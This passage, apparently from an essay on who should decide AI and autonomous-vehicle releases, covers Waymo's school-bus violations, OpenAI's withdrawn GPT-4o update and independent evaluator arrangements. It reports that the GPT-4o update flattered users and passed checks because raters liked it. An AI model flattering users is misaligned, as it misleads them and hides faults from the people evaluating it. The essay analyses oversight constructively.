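In autumn 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, because its cars kept passing stopped buses. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that Waymo declined, citing its record and claiming that its cars already outperform the average human driver.

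Waymo's figures support that answer. By its count, its cars in Austin have 2.73 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, a suspension that moved trips to human drivers would cause about one more injury crash for every 370,000 miles moved. Nobody had been hurt in the bus incidents. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, similarly wants people to judge the technology by millions of miles of data and not by isolated incidents.

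Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that nobody yet knows whether they are. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the dangerous things only a robot would do have to be weighed against those only a human would do. That is right about total harm, but the Austin district was not asking whether Waymo should exist.

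It wanted the cars off the road at certain hours, but there were other ways to protect the children. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the buses' online tracking data to steer the cars away from them. As with the Spanish calls, the company could have kept most of the benefit while removing the failure. Good average performance is a reason to run a service, but a poor reason to keep running it in conditions that the company could easily exclude.

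The average was also weak evidence about the software in question. The fault came from a release in August 2025, so most of Waymo's earlier miles were driven without it. Koopman makes a similar point and gives a rough estimate that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school-bus laws. Outsiders can't check that estimate, or Waymo's claim that the cars were better than people, without a count of how often the cars met a stopped bus.

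When a failure can't be separated from the rest of the service, the release decision has to depend more on average performance. Even then, a regulator could require that no group of road users be worse off than with human drivers. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. It appears to meet the standard for those groups, but it doesn't report a figure for children boarding school buses.

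Waymo publishes its twelve release criteria but not its targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after they settle which measures to use. One of Waymo's criteria checks whether its cars obey important traffic rules often enough to meet a set target, which can be a success rate per encounter. Outsiders do not know whether Waymo had such a target for school buses in August 2025. The release may have met a target that was too low, or there may have been no school bus target, in which case a stricter target elsewhere would have made no difference.

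### What OpenAI changed after GPT-4o

In April 2025, despite some expert testers' doubts, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and soon withdrew it. The update had passed a rough comparison with the previous version, since the users who tried it seemed to like it. But its fault was that it pleased people too much, so asking whether they were pleased could not reveal the problem. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, traces the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

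OpenAI later committed to letting people's impressions of a model block its launch over deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as well as flattery. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even small updates.

These changes give testers' doubts more weight but leave the decision with the company. Suppose one release in 20 has a serious fault, and testers object to 90% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones. If testers had a full veto, they would block about four sound releases for every faulty one. That would be too many if each objection cancelled a release, but quite tolerable if each objection delayed a chatbot by a week while someone investigated. A hospital waiting for a fix to a dangerous fault might want a shorter delay.

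### Developers, boards and regulators

Developers know their systems best and can decide fastest, but delays cost them money. An internal board, such as Waymo's Safety Board, separates the decision from the engineers who want to ship, but its members still work for the company. In the school-bus case, Waymo chose the criteria, judged the release, decided that the correction was adequate and refused the suspension.

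Regulators can act for people who never chose to use the product. Koopman proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating, either entirely or in the conditions where the violations occur. A person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably lose their licence. For a fleet, points would have to be based on violations per mile or, better, per school bus encountered, because a fleet that drives two million miles a week covers in that week what a typical American driver covers in about 150 years.

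Regulators also lack data they need. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports. But the mix alone can mislead. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and only a sixth of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile than the human benchmark. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is even further below the benchmark.

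A sensible division of labour would have an elected or public body decide how much harm is tolerable, as aviation regulators do when they link the severity of a failure to its allowed probability. Engineers would derive the pass mark from that limit, and someone independent would check the evidence. This would give the city council a question it can judge, such as whether 51 harmful errors a year are acceptable, instead of a miss rate of 0.1 per image, which few councillors could judge.

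### Access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators need information that only the developer has. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes this as a tension between access and independence. According to the paper, operators' evaluations of their own systems can be valid, but the methods should be open and the results independently replicated where possible. Waymo's published mileage made replication possible for the IIHS. Language-model developers can't publish their users' conversations in the same way, so some have begun giving independent evaluators access.

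In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The advantage of this arrangement is that people with broad access can look for problems nobody asked them to examine. They might, for instance, have noticed that expert testers were uneasy about a model whose scores looked good. The company's lack of a veto matters too, because readers couldn't trust good reports if the company could suppress bad ones. METR showed the same month that it would criticise Anthropic publicly, in its review of the company's August risk report. But the arrangement relies heavily on one organisation's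 judgement, and evaluators who work closely with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. METR can also only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner has a regulator's powers behind them. Even a narrow redaction can remove the evidence readers need to check a conclusion.

OpenAI chose a wider group, announcing agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that these organisations publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

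Four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same fault, and a defined scope makes it easier for each to finish before a launch. But a fault that falls between their scopes may be nobody's responsibility. Delaying a report can also do more damage than redacting it. If a report appears a month after a model's release, its readers can learn from it but can no longer influence the decision to release. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting its assessors state immediately, without giving details, whether they have an unresolved objection.

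Some secrecy is justified under both arrangements, because fully describing a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard could help an attacker. A third party could review disputed redactions so that the company, which has an interest in the result, is not the only judge of what is confidential.

### Sealed targets and sealed verdicts

Companies that will not publish their targets could deposit them with a regulator before each release, to be opened a year later. Researchers could then work out what a different standard would have done. Suppose that five of 40 releases later needed a recall. The case for a floor on every listed condition would be strong if such floors would have stopped four of those five and only three of the other 35. If they would also have stopped 25 of the 35, companies would be right that the floors block too many releases that needed no recall.

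Outside evaluators could do the same with their verdicts. Before each launch, they would record whether they would release the model and why, without knowing the company's decision. The most useful cases would be models that the evaluators wanted to hold back but the company released. If those models failed in use much more often than the rest, evaluators should have the power to delay a launch. If they failed no more often, the right to publish would probably be enough. Models that the company held back would provide little evidence, because nobody would see how they performed in use.

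The city council could not determine from either record whether one harmful error per million calls is the right limit. It could start by finding out how many harmful errors its call takers make now.
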